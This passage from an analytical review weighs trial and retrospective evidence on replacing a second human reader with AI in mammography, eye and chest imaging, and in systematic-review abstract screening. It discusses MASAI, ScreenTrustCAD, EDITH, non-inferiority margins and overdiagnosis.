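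A service also needs to know whose time the AI system would save. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the other centre they rose by 22%, because its panels already reviewed every case a human reader had flagged. Some services use radiographers for screen reading but not for arbitration. There, replacing the second reader could free radiographers but give more work to radiologists, who are scarcer.

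### Google's part

Google made the software, and several of the paper's authors work there, including Xi and Golden. The company set the software's threshold for each centre using 10,000 of that centre's cases, and Warren and colleagues excluded those women from the test. Google also trained the arbitrators with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases. A supplier would set thresholds and train arbitrators before a real introduction, so these steps make the test more realistic as well as less independent.

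The National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, funded the study, and Imperial College London sponsored it. Google has a commercial interest in the result. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, a newsletter article, reports that Google signed a 20-year agreement in 2023 with iCAD, a breast-imaging company, to market the software as an independent second reader. But the study's paper covers the unwelcome findings at length, and Xi and Golden mention the 93 overruled cancers in Google's own account.

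The study's registration is a weaker point. The ISRCTN entry, *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022), gives the main outcome as the software's accuracy compared with the first, second and consensus readers. It describes the arbitration study but does not list the accuracy of the pathway after arbitration as an outcome. The entry is dated June 2022, more than two months after the stated start of enrolment. Warren and colleagues say they specified the pathway comparison and its margin in advance, and the protocol they published with the paper is the first place to check this.

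### Recorded opinions in place of arbitrators

*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version of the test, run on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had separately judged whether each photograph showed any of three diseases. Baek and colleagues paired the software with one specialist and, when the two disagreed, used a second specialist's recorded opinion as the arbitrator's decision. At least two of the four authors work at VUNO, which makes the software.

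| Disease | Sensitivity, human pathway | Sensitivity, three AI pathways | Specificity, human pathway | Specificity, three AI pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2%, 91.6%, 95.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% to 99.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9%, 96.1%, 96.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% to 100.0% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5%, 99.1%, 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

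The number of human readings fell by 46% to 49%, including arbitration, though each arbitration counted as only one more reading. All the AI pathways were non-inferior with margins of 5 percentage points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity. Baek and colleagues chose these margins after the fact and took them from trials of software that reads retinal images on its own.

Unlike in London, the final decision here was always a majority vote among the software and two specialists, each judging the case independently. If both specialists missed a disease, the final decision missed it too, whatever the software found. The software's flags, right or wrong, could not affect the arbitrator's judgement. Baek and colleagues point out that this prevents automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when one's own judgement would have been better. It also means the study did not test how arbitrators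 respond to the software's findings, which decided the London result.

The choice of specialists made a large difference for macular degeneration, on which they often disagreed. One called 17.4% of the photographs positive, another 12.5% and the third 7.8%. Both AI pathways that included the first specialist found more disease than the human pathway, while the AI pathway with the other two found no more. The best AI pathway caught about 100 more of the 949 photographs showing disease than the human pathway, but it also raised about 125 more false alarms. A hospital whose specialists call fewer photographs positive might therefore gain no sensitivity from the same software.

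For retinal vein occlusion, the software and the specialist disagreed on 7.3% of photographs, while two specialists disagreed on at most 0.3%. Nearly all the extra disagreements were false alarms by the software. Arbitration using the recorded opinions dismissed at least 490 of the 492 false alarms, but it was much less effective at correcting the software's misses. For macular degeneration, it corrected between 2 and 20 of the 67 diseased photographs that the software had passed as clear.

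The right answers came largely from the same three specialists, which may have favoured the human pathway. When the specialists disagreed, they reviewed the photograph again after seeing each other's first answers, and a senior colleague settled any remaining disagreement. Baek and colleagues also excluded photographs that the senior colleague could not classify, 131 of them for macular degeneration alone. Excluding them was reasonable because there was no right answer to score against, but borderline photographs are also the ones arbitrators find hardest.

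### A test with no pathway

The chest X-ray study by Yoshida and colleagues covers even less of the reading process. Its three AI models met the 5-point margin against the first readers, but the study had no arbitration and no combined result for the software and second reader.

The reference standard also made it impossible to measure how well the whole pathway performed, because the right answers were the expert second reader's own findings. That reader found every lesion by definition, so any pathway that included that reader would score 100%, regardless of how good the first reader was or whether there was one. The models found more of the expert's lesions than the first readers did, even though the first readers could often consult earlier X-rays and the models could not. Whether a model would add anything to the expert's findings is unknown.

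False marks could create considerable extra work. The Japanese screening programme carried out 320,329 examinations in under three years, and double reading flagged 2,882 of them for suspected lung cancer. At the false-mark rates measured on healthy people, the three models would have produced about 21,000 to 47,000 false marks across the whole programme, compared with about 640 from the first readers. All three models were research versions from one company, LPIXEL, and differ from its commercial products. LPIXEL staff were among the paper's authors.

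| | Warren and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Yoshida and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Mammograms | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays |
| Human comparator | Two readers and new arbitration | Two readers and a third recorded opinion | First reader alone |
| Arbitration in the AI pathway | New, by people who saw the software's output | A recorded opinion | None |
| Margin for sensitivity | 5 points, set beforehand | 5 points, chosen afterwards | 5 points, set beforehand |
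| Margin for specificity | 5 points | 2.5 points | None |
| Difference in sensitivity | +1.2 points | −1.5 to +10.5 points | +3.2 to +18.0 points |

The large gains in the last column come from the study with the weakest comparator and no arbitration, so they are very weak evidence of what a screening programme would gain.

### What old cases leave out

Even with fresh arbitration, a study of past cases relies on first readers who expected a colleague to check their work. Readers who know that software will do the second reading might look harder, or might relax. Reading order does seem to matter. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study of 83,265 sets of Scottish mammograms, readers' opinions varied depending on whether they were reading first or second. Researchers can't adjust old decisions to show what the first readers would have decided had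 they known software would read second.

Past cases also can't show what would have happened after a call-back. Warren and colleagues count a cancer as found if the panel would have called the woman back, but a clinic would still have had to diagnose it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a Swiss team reports that 13.5% of the women with interval cancers had further investigation after the earlier screen, but it did not find the cancer. Some of the correct flags that the London panels overruled might also have led to investigations that missed the cancer.

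The biggest gap in the evidence is how arbitrators behave when their decisions affect patients. The London panels worked outside normal hours, in batches of ten cases, and knew their decisions would not affect any patient. A panel in a live service might call back more women because it fears missing a cancer, or fewer because its clinics are full. Using the same panels for both pathways removes this problem only if it affects both equally. Arbitrators might also decide differently as they gain experience with AI, which only one of the 22 had used before.

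Some evidence comes from panels that decided which women were called back. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial of 54,991 women, radiologists called back 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Among the women called back, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Multiplying the callback and cancer rates gives about 5 cancers for every 1,000 flags by a single radiologist and about 10 for every 1,000 by the software alone. The panels were therefore much more reluctant to act on the flags that led to more cancers. They may have picked out the most obvious of the software's finds, in which case the remaining flags could have been mostly false alarms. The investigators plan to count the interval cancers among the women who were not called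 back, which will show how many cancers the panels dismissed.

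## Prospective and randomised trials in breast screening

The London panels knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. In a prospective trial, people read the mammograms of women who are waiting for a result, and the women they call back have further tests. Researchers have used two designs. In a paired trial, every woman's images go through both the human and the AI pathways. In a randomised trial, each woman's images go through one pathway, chosen at random.

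### What each design can measure

A paired trial compares two pathways on the same cancers, so it can count the cancers that one pathway found and the other missed. But the clinic has to consider every woman whom either pathway flags, so each pathway makes up for the other's misses.

A paired trial can compare detection and call-backs but not interval cancers. If only the AI pathway flags a woman and tests show that she has cancer, the trial records a miss for the human pathway. She then has treatment, so nobody learns what would have happened to her with two human readers. The cancer might have caused symptoms within a year, shown up at her next screen, or never caused harm. The only interval cancers left in the trial are those that both pathways missed, and they count equally against both.

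The trial also retains every human reading. As in ordinary double reading, the first reader knows that a colleague will look at the same images, so the trial can't show how people would read without a second reader.

A randomised trial actually removes the reading. The groups start out alike except for chance differences, so a large enough difference in later cancers must come from the pathway. But a randomised trial needs several times as many cancers as a paired study for the same margin, and it can't show what the other pathway would have decided about a particular woman.

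### CADET II: one reader with older software

The Computer-Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II), published by Gilbert and colleagues as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), was an early attempt to do without the second reader. This is the study with the wide confidence interval mentioned earlier. In its software pathway, the program only marked suspicious areas for the remaining reader, so no independent judgement replaced the second human reading.

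The trial ran at three English centres that still used film. Gilbert and colleagues randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, to one reader with software, or to both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Only about 1,035 women, one in 30, therefore really lost their second reader. The main comparison was a paired one among the women who had both, and NEJM Clinician gives their number as 28,204, with 227 cancers. The published totals imply this overlap:

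| | Reader with software found it | Reader with software missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers found it | 170 | 29 | 199 |
| Two readers missed it | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Total | 198 | 29 | 227 |

The number of cancers missed by both pathways is zero by design, because the 227 include only cancers that at least one pathway found. The published sensitivities are therefore higher than the share of all cancers that each pathway found.

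The totals were almost equal, at 199 and 198, but the pathways disagreed about 57 cancers, a quarter of the total, which is why the confidence interval for the difference was so wide. The two pathways also tended to miss different kinds of cancer. Yee reports in *Double readers top CAD in finding breast tissue deformities* that a later analysis found two readers were better at spotting distortions of the breast tissue, while one reader with software was better at spotting areas that looked denser in one breast than in the other. A randomised trial could have compared the number of cancers of each type between groups, but not the two pathways' results for the same woman.

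One reader with software called back 3.9% of women and double reading 3.4%, a difference of about 140 women. Gilbert and colleagues described the difference as small but significant, and concluded that one reader with software could be an alternative to two. Earlier studies of this kind of software had found worse results. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) mentions one of them, by Fenton and colleagues.

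### ScreenTrustCAD: AI as the second reader

Dembrower and colleagues tested modern software as an independent reader in ScreenTrustCAD, a paired trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022. AuntMinnie reports that the trial included 55,581 women aged 40 to 74. (The analysis of radiologists' trust in the previous section covers 54,991 women from it.) Two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software acted as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists read without seeing the software's results. If the software's score exceeded a preset threshold, the case went to a consensus discussion, Sweden's form of arbitration, even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

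Every woman in the trial still had the usual human readings. Dembrower and colleagues worked out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. The call-back rates are from Sossavi and colleagues.

| Readers | Cancers found | Call-back rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| First radiologist and AI | 261 | 2.80% |
| AI only | 246 | 1.55% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 3.1% |

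Replacing the second radiologist with AI raised the number of cancers found from 250 to 261. It also lowered the call-back rate by 0.13 percentage points, but that change was not significant. Of the 269 cancers, the software alone flagged 19 and the second radiologist alone flagged 8. The pathway with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as the two radiologists (95% interval 1.00 to 1.09).

Dembrower and colleagues had set a generous margin of a 15% relative loss, so the lower limit only had to stay above 0.85. In the Dutch data of Coolen and colleagues, the second reader alone found 11.7% of the cancers, so a service could have dropped that reader without a replacement and still had a true loss within the margin. The result doesn't depend on the margin, however, because even the lower limit is about level with two radiologists.

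In ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 55,581 women, adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and AI found 8 more cancers, or about one per 7,000 women. It also required another 55,581 readings and led to roughly 170 more call-backs. Many services that have already bought the software would accept missing those cancers to save the second radiologist's time, but they should know that using both radiologists with AI found the most cancers.

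The "AI only" figures still depend on human review. Every case the software flagged went to a human discussion before the clinic called anyone back, and the call-back rate was low in large part because people dismissed flags at that stage. Without this review, the clinic would have called back many more women.

ScreenTrustCAD does not show how many of the 19 cancers found only by the software would have harmed the women. The clinic diagnosed all of them, along with the 8 that only the second radiologist had flagged, so none could later appear as interval cancers.

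### MASAI: triage with detection support

The Swedish MASAI trial could compare interval cancers because it was randomised. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and excluded 19 from the analysis. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

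The software gave each woman's mammograms a score from 1 to 10, and Sossavi and colleagues set out what followed:

| Score | Radiologists | Software's marks on the images |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | Hidden |
| 8–9 | 1 | Shown |
| 10 | 2 | Shown to both |

MASAI removed the second human reading for women with risk scores from 1 to 9 and kept it for those with a score of 10. About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the other 10% had two readers, the average was 1.1 readings instead of 2, a fall of 45%, which is close to the reported 44% fall in screen reading. Radiologists were to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

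In ScreenTrustCAD, the software's judgement replaced the second radiologist's. MASAI's software instead chose the number of readers, showed radiologists where to look and, for a few women, made calling back the default. The trial measured the combined effect of these changes. The detection support may have helped radiologists find extra cancers, while removing the second reader may have led them to miss others, and a comparison of two groups can't separate these effects. That would take a third group with two radiologists who both had the software's marks.

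### Why 12% fewer interval cancers is not a proven reduction

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which the researchers counted until the next screening round, or for two years after a woman's last scheduled screen. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the double-reading group. The rates were therefore 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.88, or 12% lower with AI.

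The non-inferiority margin was 20%. Interval cancers are a harm, so the AI pathway passed if the upper limit of the confidence interval was below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the pathway passed narrowly. By the usual formula for such a ratio, 83 interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group would have given an upper limit just under 1.20. With 84, two more than occurred, the limit would have been 1.21 and the pathway would have failed.

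The same confidence interval is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 62 fewer to about 32 more per 100,000 women screened. Because this range includes no difference, the trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues claim only non-inferiority for that outcome. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that the technology "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. A trial would need well over 500,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

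The trial was also small for the margin it used. If the two pathways had been equally good, with about 93 interval cancers expected in each group, the AI pathway would have passed only about one time in four. It passed because it had somewhat fewer interval cancers than double reading, whether that reflects a real advantage or chance. Narrowly passing a test this hard is still reasonable evidence against a large increase in interval cancers.

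Many news reports emphasised the types of interval cancer. The table shows the trial's counts. Only the confidence interval in the top row comes from Gommers and colleagues; the others are calculated with the same formula.

| Interval cancers | AI group | Double-reading group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) |
| Stage T2 or above (larger than 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) |
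| Any type except luminal A, usually the slowest-growing | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49–1.08) |

The pattern is encouraging because the ratio tends to be lower for more dangerous types. But every confidence interval includes 1, and because the categories overlap, the ratios are not independent evidence. Gommers and colleagues present the differences as descriptive and did not test them.

### Higher sensitivity and 65 more cancers

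Sensitivity differed most clearly between the groups, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading (p = 0.031). Both figures are far above the 48% for the human pathway in London, largely because MASAI did not count cancers found at the next screen as missed. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Telegraph India reports false-positive rates of 1.5% with AI and 1.4% with double reading. Sossavi and colleagues list call-back rates of 2.15% and 2.04% respectively, from an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women.

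Sensitivity was higher across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 71.1% against 60% for women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hard to see on a mammogram. The counts behind the overall figure need a closer look:

| | AI group | Double-reading group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
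| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (6.4 against 5.0 per 1,000 women), and the AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. A rise in detection increases sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers, because the extra cancers are added to both the numerator and the denominator. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and about a third from the drop in interval cancers, which may be due to chance.

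Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Part of that difference may be luck, although the simple formula gives a range of 1.02 to 1.36 for the ratio of the totals. The rest must be cancers that would not have been found within two years under double reading. Many of them were probably growing slowly and would have been found at the next screen or later, in which case the women could be treated earlier. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. The trial's figures count these as successes too, even though the women have surgery and perhaps radiotherapy they don't need.

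In MASAI, the AI group had higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which has not spread beyond the duct or lobule where it began and is more often harmless. The in-situ result is weak evidence against overdiagnosis. In-situ cancers rarely cause symptoms, so few show up as interval cancers (7 in the AI group and 4 in the other), and a pathway could find more of them with hardly any gain in sensitivity.

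The next screening rounds offer a better test. If the extra cancers in the AI group were found early, that group should have fewer cancers in those rounds, and the double-reading group's total should catch up. If the gap in totals persists for many years, overdiagnosis is the likelier explanation.

### EDITH: replacement and triage in one trial

No randomised trial has yet reported results for simply replacing the second reader with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025, and MASAI was the only randomised trial among them. No other randomised trial seems to have reported results by November 2026. Britain's EDITH trial will test replacement in one arm and triage in another.

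Recruitment began at Cambridge University Hospitals on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, nearly seven months after the registered start date. About 29 other sites are due to open over the following months. Women take part unless they opt out, and the planned 660,000 participants would give about 220,000 in each arm.

EDITH assigns clinic days instead of individual women, so everyone screened at one clinic on the same day is in the same arm. This is practical for services that read a day's images together. Women from the same clinic day may have more similar results than women picked at random, and the researchers will use statistical models that allow for this. Every centre runs all three arms, so the same people may read with AI on Monday and without it on Tuesday. If using AI changes how they read without it, the control arm will no longer represent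 ordinary double reading.

Each centre uses one AI system, chosen at random from those in the trial. NHS England says the team has tested four systems for accuracy. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating companies' systems on its past mammograms to see which works best with each make of X-ray machine.

The trials differ in which human reading they took away, and for whom:

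| Trial | Human reading removed in the AI pathway | Women who really lose it |
|---|---|---|
| CADET II | The second | About 1 in 30 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | The second | None |
| MASAI | The second, for scores 1–9 | About 90% of the AI group |
| EDITH, replacement arm | The second | All in the arm, except where the reader and AI disagree or AI can't process the images |
| EDITH, triage arm | The second, for low scores | Women with low scores, unless AI can't process the images |

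The University of Warwick has changed what it tells participants about the role of human experts. Its May 2026 information sheet promised that at least two human experts would make the final decisions about cancer detection. That was misleading at best, since one reader's all-clear can stand when the software agrees. The current version, *Participant Information Sheet*, promises only that at least one expert will look at every image. It also describes the AI as accurate, whereas the older sheet described it as being as accurate as a human expert.

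### EDITH's two main tests

Like MASAI, EDITH compares each AI arm with double reading, but its primary outcomes are different. The ISRCTN entry lists them as the cancer detection rate and the call-back rate.

For detection, the trial tests for superiority. The researchers regard 1 additional cancer per 1,000 women as the smallest difference that matters, and chose it to match the gain in MASAI's early results. The registry entry also uses that number in its null hypothesis, which is that the arms differ by less than 1 per 1,000 in either direction. Read literally, this is a very demanding test, because the whole confidence interval would have to lie above 1. MASAI would have failed it, with a gain of 1.4 per 1,000 and an interval from about 0.5 to 2.3. The team may have used the figure only to choose the size of the trial, and intend an ordinary test against zero. The full analysis plan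 will need to specify which test applies before anyone sees the results.

A service that wants to save time could be content with equal detection, but EDITH's entry sets no non-inferiority margin for detection. If an AI arm finds about as many cancers as two readers, the trial will have shown neither superiority nor equality. At the London centres' detection rate of 7.6 per 1,000, the confidence interval would extend about 0.5 per 1,000 on either side, or slightly more after accounting for clinic days. Equal results would still rule out losing more than about 7% of the cancers now found. The team could make that result far more useful by publishing a margin in advance.

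The AI arms must be non-inferior on call-backs, with a margin of 2 additional women per 1,000 that patient and public representatives helped to set. This is tight compared with the margin of 5 percentage points that both NHS studies of past cases used for specificity, which would allow almost 50 additional false alarms per 1,000 women. CADET II's software pathway, with 5 more call-backs per 1,000, would have fallen outside the trial's margin. If an AI arm also finds the hoped-for extra cancer per 1,000, at least one of the two additional call-backs allowed is a woman who has cancer, so at most one is a false alarm. For the confidence interval to stay under the margin, the observed rise must be below about 0.8 per 1,000 if the call-back rate is near London's 4.2%.

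The tests do not distinguish overdiagnosed cancers from harmful ones. A pathway that finds more harmless cancers therefore scores better on the first outcome, the detection rate, and the limit on call-backs does little to prevent this. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) reports that Sian Taylor-Phillips, who co-leads the trial, wants to avoid overdiagnosing minor changes that would never cause symptoms. The size, type and grade of the cancers and detection at the next screen are secondary outcomes that will help assess overdiagnosis, but the first published results may not include the later screens.

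EDITH's primary analysis will also come before the interval cancer results are known. The final analysis will follow once every woman has had a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up. If recruitment takes the three years that NHS England expects, the last women will reach that point in late 2032. EDITH should then have much more precise results than MASAI. At the London centres' rate of about 3 interval cancers per 1,000 women, each arm would have about 660. That would be enough to estimate the ratio between two arms to within about 11%, before allowing for clinic days.

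The main analysis includes the women whose images the software can't process. This dilutes any difference between the arms, but it measures the effect a screening service would get in practice. The registry lists AI failure rates as a separate outcome, which should let others judge how much dilution there was.

### Should services wait?

The argument for adopting AI now starts with MASAI, a large randomised trial in a working screening programme. AI-supported screening found more cancers with 44% less reading, and there was no sign of an increase in interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues conclude that services may consider introducing it. Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher on ScreenTrustCAD, went further in 2023, telling AuntMinnie that AI could now assist and replace radiologists' reads.

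Results from routine use are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and the call-back rate was slightly lower with AI. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while reading work fell by a third.

EDITH's final results are about six years away, and waiting for them also delays any benefit from AI support. If MASAI's gain of 1.4 cancers per 1,000 carried over to Britain's 2.1 million screens a year, AI support would find about 3,000 more cancers at screening each year. Radiologists also spend time on second readings while other patients wait for scan results. Stephen Harden of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted by LBC, sees real potential in EDITH to free up radiologists' time but says it won't be a quick fix for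 the shortage of radiologists.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled five non-randomised studies, including the German one, and found 22% more cancers with AI (interval 8% to 37%). The three randomised or paired trials showed 13% more, with an interval from 17% fewer to 55% more. They point out that a larger and more precise gain in the non-randomised studies is what confounding would produce, for instance if women screened with AI differed from the others or the programme changed in some other way at the same time. The figure of 3,000 cancers has a different weakness, because it would include all overdiagnosed cancers, and their number is unknown.

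The economic case is also unsettled. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* cites Norwegian modelling in which AI was cost-effective if it prevented even a small share of missed cancers, and says the drop in MASAI was larger than that. But the modelled result depends on a real reduction, and MASAI's confidence interval is compatible with no reduction. A full economic analysis of the trial is still under way.

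Gommers, one of the MASAI researchers, said that "our study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still has to read every mammogram (quoted in The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there could be a strong case for widespread use if the results from later screening rounds and on cost-effectiveness are favourable too. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

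The interval between screens also matters. Swedish women are screened every one and a half to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and British women every three years, so a cancer that a single reader misses in Britain has longer to grow before the next screen.

On this evidence, a programme much like Sweden's could reasonably introduce MASAI's form of triage now, with the same detection support and a second reader for the highest scores, as long as it keeps counting interval cancers and can bring the second reader back. The best evidence for replacing the second reader for every woman comes from paired trials and past cases, neither of which can show what happens to interval cancers when that reader is gone. A service considering this should wait for EDITH's results, preferably including those on interval cancers.

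Early adoption could also make the remaining uncertainty permanent. Once a whole programme has dropped its second readers, it has no comparison group, and a modest rise in interval cancers would be hard to distinguish from a change in the population or in record-keeping. By then, the radiologists will also have moved to other work. A service under pressure can keep a comparison group by randomly assigning each clinic day to use either AI or two readers, as EDITH does. It would save some reading time immediately and could still detect whether the new pathway was missing cancers.

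## Replacing a reviewer in systematic reviews

A reviewer who overlooks a trial may do no harm if the remaining trials already give the right answer, but may otherwise mislead every doctor who relies on the review. By comparison, a mammogram reader who overlooks a cancer harms one woman. Tests of AI systems in systematic reviewing nearly always count missed studies, which is easier than finding out whether the misses changed the review's conclusions.

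### What the second reviewer does

After screening, reviewers begin data extraction, copying from each paper the facts the review will use, such as how many patients took a drug and how many of them died. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026) write in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* that two trained researchers traditionally do this step independently too.

Keeping an irrelevant record only adds the time needed to read the full paper, but a study that both reviewers discard is lost to the review. A wrong number copied from a paper goes straight into the review's calculations.

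### When a missed study changes the answer

Many reviews of treatments include a meta-analysis, which averages the results of the trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In an invented review, four small trials each find that a drug lowers the risk of death by 30%, and one large trial finds that it raises the risk by 5%. The risk ratio is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it, so a value below 1 favours the drug. (On the log scale, the standard error is 0.20 for each small trial and 0.08 for the large one.)

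| Trials in the meta-analysis | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.90 | 0.79 to 1.01 | No clear benefit |
| One small trial missed | 0.92 | 0.81 to 1.05 | No clear benefit |
| The large trial missed | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.85 | Clear benefit |

Missing one of the five trials gives a sensitivity of 80%, whether that trial is small or large. Missing a small trial doesn't change the review's conclusion, but missing the large one turns an uncertain result into a strong case for the drug.

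Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues planned a way to measure how missing studies in quicker literature searches affects a review's conclusions. They would remove the studies that a quick search misses and redo the meta-analysis. The new result would count as incorrect if it gained or lost statistical significance, ignoring small shifts in the p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, or if the relative risk changed by more than 25 percentage points. The review's authors would then say whether they would keep their conclusion, word it more cautiously, withdraw it or reverse it. The same procedure would work for studies that an AI system discards.

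Some of the earlier research they cite is reassuring about studies missed by database searches, but it may not apply to AI screening. In a test on chronic depression, electronic searches found 42 of 50 relevant studies. The investigators judged that the other eight, which also had a higher risk of bias, would not have affected the conclusions. An AI system reading abstracts might miss different studies, including a large trial with an unusual abstract.

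### Models from 2024 on 23 Cochrane reviews

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested language models on all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database. They repeated the original searches, which returned 119,695 usable records, and counted a record as eligible if the published review had included it, which gave 271 eligible records. The record counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

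| Model | Eligible records missed, of 271 | Sensitivity | Records kept | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 100% | 69,700 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 90.4% | 6,300 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43 | 84.1% | 27,000 | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 48 | 82.3% | 2,300 | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66 | 75.6% | 3,000 | 6.8% |

The predictive values are very low partly because only about one record in 440 was eligible. How much the low values matter depends on what people do with the records a model keeps. Suppose one person screens everything, GPT-4o replaces the second screener, and someone rechecks every abstract GPT-4o keeps. Sanghera and colleagues put the fastest human rate at about two abstracts a minute. At that speed, a second human screening of all 23 reviews would take about 1,000 hours, while rechecking the abstracts GPT-4o kept would take about 53 hours, or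 about 580 with GPT-3.5.

About 25 of every 26 abstracts on GPT-4o's list would be irrelevant, though. A reviewer who gets used to rejecting them might also reject the eligible one, much as the London arbitrators overruled many of the software's correct flags. Sanghera and colleagues tested a person and a model together only on a set of 800 records, because having people rescreen the full search results, 119,695 records, was not feasible.

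Those 800 records also weaken the main result. Sanghera and colleagues used them to choose the best instructions for each model, and by the published counts the set must have included all 271 eligible records. The full test added only ineligible records, so it is unsurprising that sensitivity stayed about the same, and this does not show that the models would do as well on new reviews. GPT-3.5's perfect score is weaker still, because Sanghera and colleagues chose its instructions after those instructions had produced a perfect score on the same eligible records.

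Whether the models outperform people depends on which people they are compared with. Three researchers from outside the original review teams screened the 800 records and found between 72.0% and 77.5% of the eligible ones. Sanghera and colleagues also cite earlier research in which one trained screener found 87% of eligible records and two found 97%. GPT-4o's result fell between those two figures. Only GPT-3.5 found more than the pair, by keeping 58% of all records.

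### Leaving the low-ranked records unread

A review team would save more time if nobody had to read the records that an AI system ranks as least likely to qualify. This resembles giving a woman the all-clear without a human reading. Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, tested the idea on 25 Cochrane reviews with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The model ranked 144,120 abstracts using each review's criteria and one example of an included trial. Sung and colleagues had decided beforehand to call a tool highly useful if it ranked every eligible study in its top 500 or top 15%.

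GPT-5 fell well short. The top 15% of its ranking included 425 of the 535 papers that reported a study's main results (79%) and 383 of the 588 supplementary papers, such as protocols and subgroup analyses (65%). It ranked one main-results paper below 89% of all the abstracts.

The 89% depends on a single badly ranked paper, and even two human screeners don't find every study. The 79% is more informative, because a team that read only the top 15% would miss a fifth of the main-results papers, far more than two people miss in the research that Sanghera and colleagues cite. Missing supplementary papers matters less, because a team that has found a trial's main report can often trace its protocol.

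ASReview, a program that learns from a reviewer's decisions during screening, did better on ten of the reviews. It put 89% of the included papers among the first 500 abstracts it offered for each review, so a person would have read at most 6% of the total. Sung and colleagues stopped at 500, so their test can't show how soon the other 46 papers would have appeared.

Sung and colleagues conclude that people still need to review all the abstracts, but this does not settle whether each abstract needs two human reviewers. If one person reads everything and an AI system is the second reviewer, any abstract the person wants to keep stays in, even if the system ranks it low.

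### Full papers and newer models

Published tests use models much older than those on sale. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (August 2026), Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues tested two models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and one from February 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used five reviews from their own department and told the models to keep any record whose eligibility was unclear from the abstract.

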